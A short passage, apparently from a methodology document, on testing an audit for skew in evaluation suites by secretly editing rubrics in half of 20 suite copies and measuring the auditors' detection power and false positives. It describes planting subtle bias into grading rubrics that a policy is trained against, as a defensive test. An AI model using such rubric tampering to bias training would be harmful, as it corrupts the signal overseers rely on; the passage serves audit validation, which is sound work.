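An audit for aggregate skew needs to be tested on whole suites. The team could make 20 copies of the suite and edit the rubrics in 10 of them to add an average slope of 0.01 for some behavior, without telling the auditors which behavior or which copies. If the auditors identified 8 of the 10 skewed copies, the audit's estimated power would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The auditors should also report how many of the 10 unedited copies they wrongly called skewed. Repeating a mostly automated audit 20 times may be practical, but repeating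 hundreds of hours of reading usually won't be.

The team should add planted cases only to the reviewers' copies, so that the cases never enter the frozen suite and the policy can't train on them.
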